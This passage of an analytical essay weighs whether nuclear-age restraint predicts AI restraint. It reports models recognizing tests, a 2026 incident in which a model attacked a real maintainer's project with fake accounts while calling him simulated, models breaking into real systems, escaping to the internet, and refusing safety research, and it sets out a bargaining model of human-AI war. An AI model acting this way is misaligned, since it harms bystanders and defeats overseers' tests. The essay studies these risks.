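Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of eight, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Both also underestimated the speed of AI progress. The superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. When the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions, however, it found that accuracy on them was unrelated to people's estimates of extinction, so the groups'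 forecasting record does not settle which of them is right about that risk.

The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The gap was much smaller for the next thousand years, over which the skeptics gave about a 30 percent chance of some very bad outcome from AI and the concerned group about 40 percent. The two groups seem to have disagreed more about how soon the danger will come and how bad it will be than about whether AI is dangerous.

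The formula for flawed arguments changes the skeptics' estimate by a much larger factor than the concerned group's. A skeptic who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other side is right should put the risk by 2100 at about 2.1 percent (0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 20), nearly eighteen times the skeptics' figure. A member of the concerned group who makes the same allowance should only go from 20 to 18 percent. The skeptics may already have allowed for being wrong, in which case they should not do so again. But to arrive at 0.12 percent, they can have given the concerned group at most a 0.6 percent chance of being right, which is very confident for a forecast about a technology that does not exist yet.

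AI researchers give higher figures than superforecasters do, but their answers depend on the wording. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Respondents who were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power gave a median of 5 percent. Others were asked about the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. This looks like the error that Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made about the invasion of Poland.

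By 2026, disagreement about the speed of progress seemed less likely to explain the gap. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel when AI would outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks well-informed people disagree so strongly about superintelligence because they sincerely start from different assumptions. Nielsen finds it too glib to blame self-interest, as some observers do, because many worried researchers have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI, and skeptics want to stay alive at least as much as they want money. Some people dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible, while Nielsen worries more about the dangerous technologies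 that AI would help people invent. Most surveys combine these two dangers, so their figures are not estimates of the risk from misaligned AI alone.

### What thousands of safe trials show

Developers can't observe the frequency of AI takeovers, but they can count how often a system misbehaves in tests. If a system misbehaves in 0.1 percent of trials, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in 3,000 independent trials is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A tester who sees none in 3,000 trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials without misbehavior.

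An upper limit of 0.1 percent on the failure rate is not very reassuring for a system that many people use. At a billion uses a day, the system could still fail up to a million times a day. Most of those failures would be harmless, but a single one may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 30 scenarios and makes 100 slightly different versions of each, the system may handle all the versions of a scenario the same way. If it does, the 3,000 trials provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the limit rises to about 10 percent.

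Above all, the tests have to resemble real use. Nobody can safely give an AI system a real opportunity to take over the world to see whether it would. Weapons designers had a similar difficulty before the first atomic test, because a bomb needs a critical mass to explode and they would have learned little from a smaller version. But plutonium behaves the same way in a test as in a war, while an AI system may not. The Castle Bravo test revealed its designers' mistake when the bomb exploded.

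### Models that recognize tests

An AI system may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a misaligned system behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, and never mistakes real use for a test. Then only the tests it fails to recognize provide evidence about its behavior in use. The table shows what testers could conclude from 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

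| Share of tests the system recognizes | Upper limit on its failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| All | No limit |

In practice, testers do not know which row applies. Needham and colleagues tried to find out in 2025 by showing AI models transcripts of tests and of real use and asking which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but people did better, scoring 0.92.

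The problem appears to have grown in 2026. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, found more signs than before that the model recognized when it was being tested. In October the UK AI Security Institute reported on a July test in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but described the scenario as a test more often. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognizing a test.

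Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. In the same replays, telling the original model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce its attacks. If it had attacked only because it thought nothing was real, it should have attacked less, unless it did not believe what it was told. A model that wrongly thinks it is in a test can also act recklessly and do real harm. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its models broke into real systems after being told that they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

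Researchers can try to get around the problem by building tests from records of real use, or by weakening the signals inside a model that are associated with recognizing a test. When Anthropic weakened these signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This method gives testers a rough idea of how much a model's good behavior depends on recognizing the test, but only if they have found the right signals.

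### Learning from small failures

One possible reply, based on Shah's argument from gradual progress, is that nobody needs to calculate the risk in advance if developers can learn from small failures. Shah told 80,000 Hours that researchers can already study many of the underlying problems, such as how to supervise AI systems and understand their reasoning. They can try a solution, see how it fails and improve it.

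Nielsen describes humanity's usual approach to new technology as mostly allowing innovation and dealing with problems as they appear. Asbestos and leaded gasoline caused great harm before anyone dealt with them, but Nielsen thinks that for every such case there are thousands in which existing institutions largely overcame the early problems. These technologies seldom came with a reliable risk estimate, so the lack of one for AI does not by itself show that the approach will fail.

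Small failures can also improve the estimates. Ord and colleagues note that if a theory of a rare disaster also predicts smaller, more common ones, people can test the theory by counting those. For example, if a theory predicted that AI systems would evade their operators' controls in minor ways ten times a year, and it happened a hundred times, researchers would have good reason to distrust the theory's estimate of how likely a takeover is.

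The approach depends on capabilities growing slowly enough for institutions to adapt, and Nielsen warns that experts can miss a sudden jump. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, told President Truman "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off, but his expertise was in chemical explosives.

The estimate also depends on large failures having the same causes as small ones. Castle Bravo is encouraging in one way, because the scientists survived their mistake and learned from it, and lithium-7 became a standard ingredient of later American hydrogen bombs. But the United States had already tested a large hydrogen device in 1952. That device used liquid deuterium as fuel, so the designers learned nothing about lithium-7 from its success. An AI company that changes its training method could likewise have years of safe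 releases but no experience with the new method.

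## Whether an AI system would hold back as human leaders did

If developers cannot calculate how likely a system is to cause a catastrophe, what it would do given the chance matters a great deal. The system version of the argument is that a capable AI system might hold back, because humans who could have started a nuclear war did. Whether an AI system would do the same depends on what stopped the humans.

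### What held the leaders back

Fear of death made leaders cautious, since anyone who started an all-out nuclear war would probably have been killed in it, along with their family. An AI system has no inborn fear of death, but it could have a reason to avoid destruction. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, notes that a system with almost any goal, even making paperclips, has a reason to resist being switched off. Such a system would not start a war that it expected to destroy it. But it might survive many disasters that people would not, such as an attack with biological weapons. Its motive to stay on could also make it more dangerous, by giving it a reason to disable whoever controls the off-switch.

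They also cared about particular people and places. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, kept Kyoto off the list of targets for the atomic bomb, partly because he knew and admired the city. Nagasaki replaced it on the list, so even in humans this motive protects only some places. An AI system has no hometown or children. It may have learned from human writing to describe Kyoto with affection, but that doesn't show it would give up a goal to save the city.

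Moral revulsion, such as Truman's horror at killing so many civilians, is the motive that AI systems are most likely to have learned in some form. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then train them further by rewarding answers that people judge helpful, honest and harmless. Human writing about nuclear weapons includes work like Hersey's report from Hiroshima, but Payne (2026) points out in *AI Arms and Influence* that it also includes a large Cold War literature in which strategists treat small nuclear weapons as usable.

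Leaders also needed their societies to survive, since they would gain little from ruling a ruined country. AI systems currently depend on people too, because people run the power plants, make the chips and repair the machines. This may be the strongest reason for a present-day system not to destroy humanity, whatever its goals. That reason would disappear if robots and other AI systems could do the same work.

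Finally, subordinates could refuse. Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from the submarine B-59, and Petrov reported a missile warning as a false alarm. An AI system that acts through copies of itself may lack this safeguard. Suppose three officers must all approve a launch, and each would wrongly approve it half the time. If they judge independently, all three approve one time in eight. Three copies of one system that always reason alike would all approve one time in two.

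AI models can also refuse, however. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, both from Anthropic, often refused to help with the research. A model that refuses orders could stop a reckless person or another AI system, but it could also hinder research meant to make AI safe.

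### Why a misaligned system might still prefer peace

Even if a misaligned system lacked most of these motives, an optimist could still expect it to hold back because fighting is wasteful. Of the reasons for restraint, this is the one that any capable agent is most likely to share. Most conflicts between people with opposed goals end in some sort of deal. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, examines whether conflicts between humans and AI would too, using the bargaining model of war that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995.

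Suppose an AI system and humanity are disputing 100 units of resources. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy 20 units. Fighting is then worth 40 units on average to each side, half of the remaining 80. Each side would prefer any deal that gives it more than 40, so they could agree to give the AI system anything between 40 and 60.

More generally, if the AI system would win with probability *p* and war would destroy a share *d* of the resources, the deals that both sides prefer to war give the AI system a share between

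*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

The distance between these limits is *d*. So as long as the two sides agree about the odds, there is a deal that both prefer to war, however unequal the sides are. A more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Poor information is the first way this can go wrong, in Goldstein's account. If each side is optimistic about its own chances, their minimum demands can add up to more than there is to share. The following table uses the same 100 units and loss of 20.

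| AI's estimate of its chance of winning | Humans' estimate of the AI's chance | Least the AI accepts | Least humans accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 60% | 40% | 48 | 48 | 4 |
| 70% | 30% | 56 | 56 | None (12 short) |
| 30% | 0% | 24 | 80 | None (4 short) |

In the last row, the AI system makes a modest estimate of its chances, but the humans think they can't lose. Goldstein thinks humans are likely to be overconfident in this way, because many people doubt that AI systems could ever be more than obedient tools.

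Goldstein gives several other reasons to expect disagreement. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war. There has never been a war between humans and AI, and one might be fought mostly over computers and data, with weapons nobody has used before. People have little insight into how AI systems reach their decisions, and the systems often behave unexpectedly in new situations. Both sides would also have a reason to bluff. He accepts that if a war is hard to predict, both sides might be uncertain in the same way and so not disagree, but he expects humans and AI systems to analyze the evidence differently.

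The model also suggests a reason for nuclear restraint that may not apply to AI. If a war would destroy more than half of everything at stake, a deal exists even when both sides are certain they would win, because each would demand less than half. An all-out nuclear war easily meets that condition. An AI system that could disable its opponents with a cyberattack or an engineered disease might leave the factories and power plants intact. If only 5 percent of the resources were at risk, a disagreement of about five percentage points over the odds of winning would rule out a deal.

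### When one side is getting stronger

The second problem is that a shift in power could undo any deal AI systems make today. They are likely to become more capable, possibly in sudden jumps or by improving themselves.

Suppose the two sides will divide another 100 units later, and whoever wins a war now takes the 160 units that are left of both pots. Humans have a 70 percent chance of winning today, so war now is worth 112 units to them. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 100 units from the first pot, and their share of the second depends on how strong the AI system has become by then.

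If the AI system's chance of winning has risen from 30 to 70 percent, humans can still insist on 24 units, because that is what fighting would be worth to them. Peace is worth up to 124 to them, so a deal is possible. If its chance has risen to 95 percent, they can insist on only 4 units, and peace is worth at most 104. The AI system could promise to be more generous, but nothing would make it keep the promise, so humans do better by attacking now. A longer future makes the problem worse. With two later pots instead of one, even a rise to 70 percent leads to war, because war is worth 168 to humans and peace is worth at most 148.

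In this example, humans are tempted to strike and the AI system wants to wait. A hostile system that expects to grow stronger therefore has good reason to be peaceful while it is weak, although it might strike first if it saw an attack coming.

Goldstein adds that some deals would themselves shift power. An AI system becomes weaker if it accepts an off-switch and stronger if humans let it improve itself, so a stable compromise on either is hard to find. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attempt to prevent such a shift.

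But nuclear history also contains a huge shift in power that did not lead to war. In the late 1940s the United States could see that the Soviet Union would eventually get the bomb, and some prominent people recommended attacking first, but the American government did not attack. This is some evidence of human restraint, though the United States was the declining power, and in the AI case the declining power would be humanity.

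### When there is no obvious place to stop

Even a war can stay limited if both sides want it to. Goldstein gives an example in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore prefers to limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

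Schelling argued that enemies get this confidence from focal points, obvious stopping places that each expects the other to recognize, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. On this view, states refrain from using nuclear weapons partly because each expects the others to refrain.

Focal points usually depend on the two sides being alike in some way. A state that spares enemy cities can hope that the enemy will spare its own. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, and their data centers may be inside human cities, so there may be nothing for humans to spare in return.

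Goldstein's remedies address these causes of war. Governments could measure AI capabilities better and limit how fast they grow. They could also trade with AI systems, which would give both sides more to lose, or even give the systems a territory, such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of a published "price list" for retaliation, which might match each human city to a particular cluster of computers. Some of these remedies could conflict. A territory of its own would give an AI system something to lose, but it would also give the system more power, and a shift in power is one of the causes of war that the remedies are meant to address.

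### A deal need not be a good one

Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems about as powerful as humans. He says strategic models do not apply to vastly stronger systems, just as they do not apply to people stepping on anthills.

The formula shows why. If an AI system had a 99 percent chance of winning and a war would destroy only 1 percent of the resources, both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but those deals would leave humans with only 1 to 2 percent of everything. That might be enough for a good life if AI had made the world enormously richer, or it might not be enough to live on. Humans mostly avoid jellyfish even though they could wipe them out, as some optimists point out, but humans have also destroyed many rainforest species that they had nothing against, because they wanted the land.

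The bargaining argument is good evidence that conflicting goals do not have to lead to war. It is weaker evidence that AI systems would hold back in the way that matters to people, because it depends on both sides judging the odds similarly, on power changing slowly, and on humans remaining strong enough to be worth bargaining with.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can study whether an AI system would hold back by asking it to play a leader with nuclear weapons, since they can't put it in charge of real ones. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that language models that are now long out of date tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

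Payne ran a more elaborate tournament with three later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two players led rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an accident replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent was not told it was accidental.

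In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

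The last column needs some care because its percentages come from only 14 performances by each model, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice to start an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen something less extreme and an accident escalated it.

Payne concludes that the models treated all-out war as the limit, whereas states since 1945 have treated any nuclear use as the limit. He suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. He also considers the possibility that the human taboo on using nuclear weapons may be weaker than it looks, because no crisis has yet put enough pressure on it.

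GPT-5.2 seems to have learned a form of moral restraint. It avoided population centers and described its strikes as limited, though it never expressed horror at them. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 percent of the time and lost every game against another model. When it faced defeat at a deadline, it used them every time. Payne thinks this restraint probably comes from training on human ratings, and that such training raises the threshold for using nuclear weapons without ruling out their use.

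Even when losing, no model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minor concession to complete surrender. The closest they came was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of all choices. This may be the most important contrast with the nuclear record, because human restraint has often meant accepting a loss, as in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

### Whether the models treated the game as a game

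The models may have been playing to win, as peaceful people do when they drop atomic bombs in strategy games. Few people would treat those moves as evidence of what the same players would do as president. Payne's games had winners and losers, so a model that made concessions was likely to lose. The instructions also encouraged some players to be aggressive. One included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as a reason to threaten an all-out attack. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial.

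The tournament also had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been more restrained under the same rules. Payne describes an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, but that game had no nuclear options.

Later work supports the objection. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them was always the winning move. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in a board game. The models' reluctance therefore depended on whether the question seemed to be about real weapons, as a sensible person's would.

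But some of the differences are hard to explain this way. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English. Perhaps they learned attitudes from Japanese writing about the bomb. If so, their restraint would be a learned version of human revulsion, but it would depend on the language of the conversation. The review also cites a finding that rewording a crisis scenario, or simply running it again, can change a model's decision.

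So these experiments don't show how often an AI system would use real nuclear weapons, but they do show that a model can refuse in one setting and launch in another. Refusing when asked is therefore poor evidence of restraint elsewhere. The objection also assumes that a model can tell a game from reality, and in July 2026 one model failed to.

### A test that reached real people

That month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and disabled the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it tried to get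 malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they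 asked it whether the attack would harm a real person.

After about four of these statements, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16 statements, it carried on in each of the 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it carried on in only 3 of 25.

A direct order stopped the model in 22 of 25 runs, whereas none of the 16 statements about the person it would harm had ever stopped it. This is useful to an operator who foresees a danger and forbids it. But Truman stopped the atomic bombing without being ordered to, after he learned how many civilians it was killing. The system version relies on this kind of restraint, in which an agent that understands the harm holds back by itself. Mythos 5 could state the harm when asked, but it did not hold back until it was ordered to.

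Five of the six other models in this comparison showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5.

### Reasoning towards the convenient answer

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. They found 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 argued that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking an outsider, so the maintainer could not be an outsider. It also treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although the year was 2026.

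Anthropic found similar bias in the four other incidents it investigated, along with a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task. The institute's researchers suspect that training rewards models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them complete their work, but say their evidence is indirect.

People do this too, and Truman's belief that Hiroshima was a military target may be an example. But Truman acted differently once he learned the truth, whereas correcting Mythos 5 in the experiment changed only what it said.

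### Which models held back, and why

The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether other models would attack outsiders. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and recorded the main reason stated in the models' written reasoning when they did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
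| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but only Opus 5.5 appears to have shown restraint. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would not work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave similar reasons against atomic bombing in Korea, and such reasons no longer apply once an attack would work.

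Among OpenAI's models, the attack rate rose from 0 to 7 to 32 percent over three generations. It should have fallen as the models became more capable if restraint came naturally to any capable agent. The rate also rose from Claude Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5, although Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, so its true rate may be higher. Anthropic's later models are also capable, but they hardly attacked. The difference between the two companies suggests that restraint depends more on how developers train a system than on how capable it is. If so, the system version is not really independent of the developer version, because AI systems will hold back only if their developers have taught them to.

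It is unclear whether Anthropic has succeeded, because its later models may just have been better at recognizing a test. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent of runs, far less often than in the reasoning of those later models.

In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Its attacks may therefore have been moves in a game, and the 32 percent may instead overstate what it would do in reality. But Mythos 5 said much the same about a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI finding that signs of a model thinking it was in a simulation appeared in 0.76 percent of the company's real internal use. At that rate, a company that runs a million tasks would see such signs thousands of times. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence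 even if the model says that nothing is real.

None of this shows that these models would cause a catastrophe if they could. The scenarios were all cybersecurity exercises, and the harm was tiny compared with a nuclear war. The researchers think Mythos 5 was probably trying to finish its task, not to gain power for itself. A person who cheats on an exam to avoid failing would not necessarily kill someone for the same reason, and a model may also treat greater harms differently.

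## Nuclear accidents, inspections and treaties as a better comparison

Defenders of the nuclear comparison can drop the claim about war and still draw on other evidence. Since 1945 people have run hundreds of nuclear reactors, moved tens of thousands of bombs by truck and aircraft, and let foreign inspectors stand outside their missile factories. The safety work on reactors and bombs was meant to prevent harm that nobody wanted, and the inspections were meant to let rivals check each other's promises. Both tasks are closer to the problem of misaligned AI than a president's decision not to attack is.

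Scholars mostly use the comparison this way. Hatz sorts the 43 works in the 2025 review into four areas: the early years of a new technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. Ord, for instance, points out that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because their ideas would leak and rivals would be close behind.

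None of the four areas is about forecasting whether AI developers will hold back, partly because Hatz left out works that made no recommendations, which excluded any paper that offered only a forecast. Still, the four areas show that scholars can find the comparison useful without being reassured by it.

### A reactor accident

Shah suggested Chernobyl as a comparison in 2019 because nobody wants a reactor accident, including the people who cause one. He asked why everyone couldn't also agree that they don't want AI accidents. A reader answered that two rival teams might each prefer a misaligned system to losing. Shah thought this still sounded like nuclear power. He said two countries could race for cheap energy and risk a meltdown, but it would surely be better to let the other one win. Another participant pointed out that everyone wants to avoid accidents but people disagree about how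 much to give up to prevent them, and that serious accidents have happened.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986 during a safety test. The operators wanted to know whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running in a power cut. They let the reactor drift into an unstable state, and when they pressed the button to shut it down, the graphite tips of the control rods briefly sped up the reaction. Soviet engineers had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but nobody had made sure the operators at Chernobyl understood it.

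About 30 people died within a few months, nearly all of them plant workers and firefighters. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people, and in a 2005 report United Nations agencies and the affected countries projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among those most exposed. The people running the reactor were among the victims, as AI developers would be, but most of those who suffered had no say in the test, so Shah's comparison is a good one in this respect.

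The comparison is much weaker on reversibility. The land around Chernobyl is still largely closed, but the plant's three other reactors were restarted, and the last ran until December 2000. If an AI system took control of the world, people might be unable to regain it.

People also learned from Chernobyl. Engineers changed the fuel and control rods in other reactors of the same type, governments agreed to warn each other of accidents, and in 1989 the world's nuclear plant operators founded an association to review each other's safety. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that people could not learn this way from a disaster with superintelligence, because humanity gets only one attempt.

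Readers of Shah's interview raised the same problem. One doubted that AI researchers would become careful enough without an AI equivalent of Chernobyl, and called reactor design the only field where people are close to paranoid enough. Another replied that Shah was describing gradual progress, in which humanity would survive such an accident. The reactor comparison therefore fits failures that happen before an AI system is strong enough to take control, but not a takeover itself, which is the failure people fear most.

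Nuclear power has had serious accidents even though the field is very cautious. Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the three best-known accidents destroyed five reactors (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or about one for every 4,000 reactor-years. That may be a tolerable record for a technology whose worst accident probably caused some thousands of deaths, but it would be a terrible one if a single accident could kill everyone. Nuclear power therefore gives some support to the claim that developers of a dangerous technology will be careful, but it is evidence against the claim that careful developers can prevent a catastrophe.

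After Three Mile Island, American reactor operators also set up an institute to inspect their plants, because an accident at one could turn the public against them all. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI firms are likewise "hostages of one another" and could learn from how the nuclear industry regulated itself. But in 1979 American power companies mostly had local monopolies, so they did not lose customers by being cautious. A government regulator could also shut down their plants.

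Much of the recent work that Hatz reviews would give AI companies a regulator of this kind. Under one proposal, common in nuclear regulation, developers would have to show that certain risks are below a set limit. Under another, they would decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents. Both would help with the problem at Chernobyl, where people knew about a fault but did not act on it. But the first is hard to apply to misalignment because nobody can yet calculate the risk.

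### How engineers made bombs safer

Nuclear weapon designers had to meet the conflicting demands that a bomb always explode when the president orders it to and never explode otherwise.

In a modern plutonium bomb, the high explosive around the core has to go off at two or more points at exactly the same moment to squeeze the core evenly. A crash or a bullet is more likely to set it off at only one point, which should blow the core apart without a nuclear explosion. American designers call a weapon one-point safe if a detonation at any one point has at most a one-in-a-million chance of releasing nuclear energy equal to more than four pounds of TNT. Designers could not assume that a weapon would be this safe. In December 1957, a safety test in Nevada called Coulomb-C exploded with the force of about 500 tons of TNT.

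The work made a difference within a decade. American bombers carrying four hydrogen bombs each crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. In both crashes, the high explosive in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the area, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Another danger was that a fire might send stray electricity to the detonators. In the early 1970s engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, addressed this by combining a "strong link" with a "weak link". The strong link is a switch that stays open unless it receives a particular pattern of signals, which a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. The weak link is a part that the bomb needs to detonate and that heat destroys early. In a fire, it fails before the strong link does, so the bomb can no longer detonate by the time the switch might melt.

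Thousands of older weapons lacked these parts. Robert Peurifoy, a senior engineer at Sandia, spent years trying to get the military to modify or withdraw them. In 1974 a Sandia vice president warned the government about them in a letter. But the Air Force kept one type of missile that worried Peurifoy on bombers ready for takeoff until 1990.

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, draws lessons for AI from *Command and Control*, Eric Schlosser's history of this work. One is that governments will sometimes spend billions on safety, even when it makes their weapons slightly less reliable in war. They required two people to act together and installed codes in hundreds of silos. Another is that concerns about a dangerous deployment can reach the president and lead to its end, though perhaps only when the deployment is not too urgent. This happened with the nuclear-armed bombers that the United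 States used to keep in the air.

Roger also thinks much depended on individuals. Some safety measures might never have happened if someone had not sent a written report to a superior, who would then have been to blame for ignoring it. Journalists helped by investigating accidents, and *Red Alert*, a novel about an accidental nuclear war, made people more willing to pay for prevention. Some nuclear scientists later regretted not telling the public more. Roger thinks the nuclear effort was slower than it should have been, but still more consequential than what developers now invest in securing AI.

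This is better evidence for the developer version than the absence of war, because it shows people doing expensive work to prevent an accident that had not yet happened. But Roger is not sure that the absence of nuclear war is very informative about AI, which would be a new intelligent species. That difference also limits what weapon safety can teach us about AI. Strong and weak links work because heat and electricity follow known laws and bombs don't try to get around their own switches, whereas a capable AI system might try to get around its safeguards, as OpenAI found when one of its research models got onto the internet.

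A country can benefit from sharing some safety technologies with an enemy. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from using a weapon without authorization. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former deputy national security adviser, who wants an equivalent for AI that "you would want your competitors to use." Sharing makes even more sense for misaligned AI than for bombs, since a rival's accident could kill everyone. But research by Ding, described by Hatz, found that sharing complex safety technologies requires much more trust because explaining them can expose secrets. A developer that explains how it monitors a model may likewise reveal how it trained the model.

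### Inspectors at the factory gate

Panda and James McKeon, writing in September 2026, distinguish two kinds of nuclear verification that people who want AI agreements often confuse. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries are not diverting material from civilian nuclear programs to bombs. Arms control verification lets rival states check that each is keeping to agreed limits. It can be entirely remote, like the network of sensors that detects nuclear tests, or very intrusive.

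The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had some of the more intrusive inspections. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah. A later treaty extended the American inspections. The 1987 treaty also banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

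Panda and McKeon think that the main obstacles to good verification have been political rather than technical. A failed negotiation in 1963, described in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), illustrates this. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Each government chose its number by deciding how much doubt it would accept, not by scientific calculation. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

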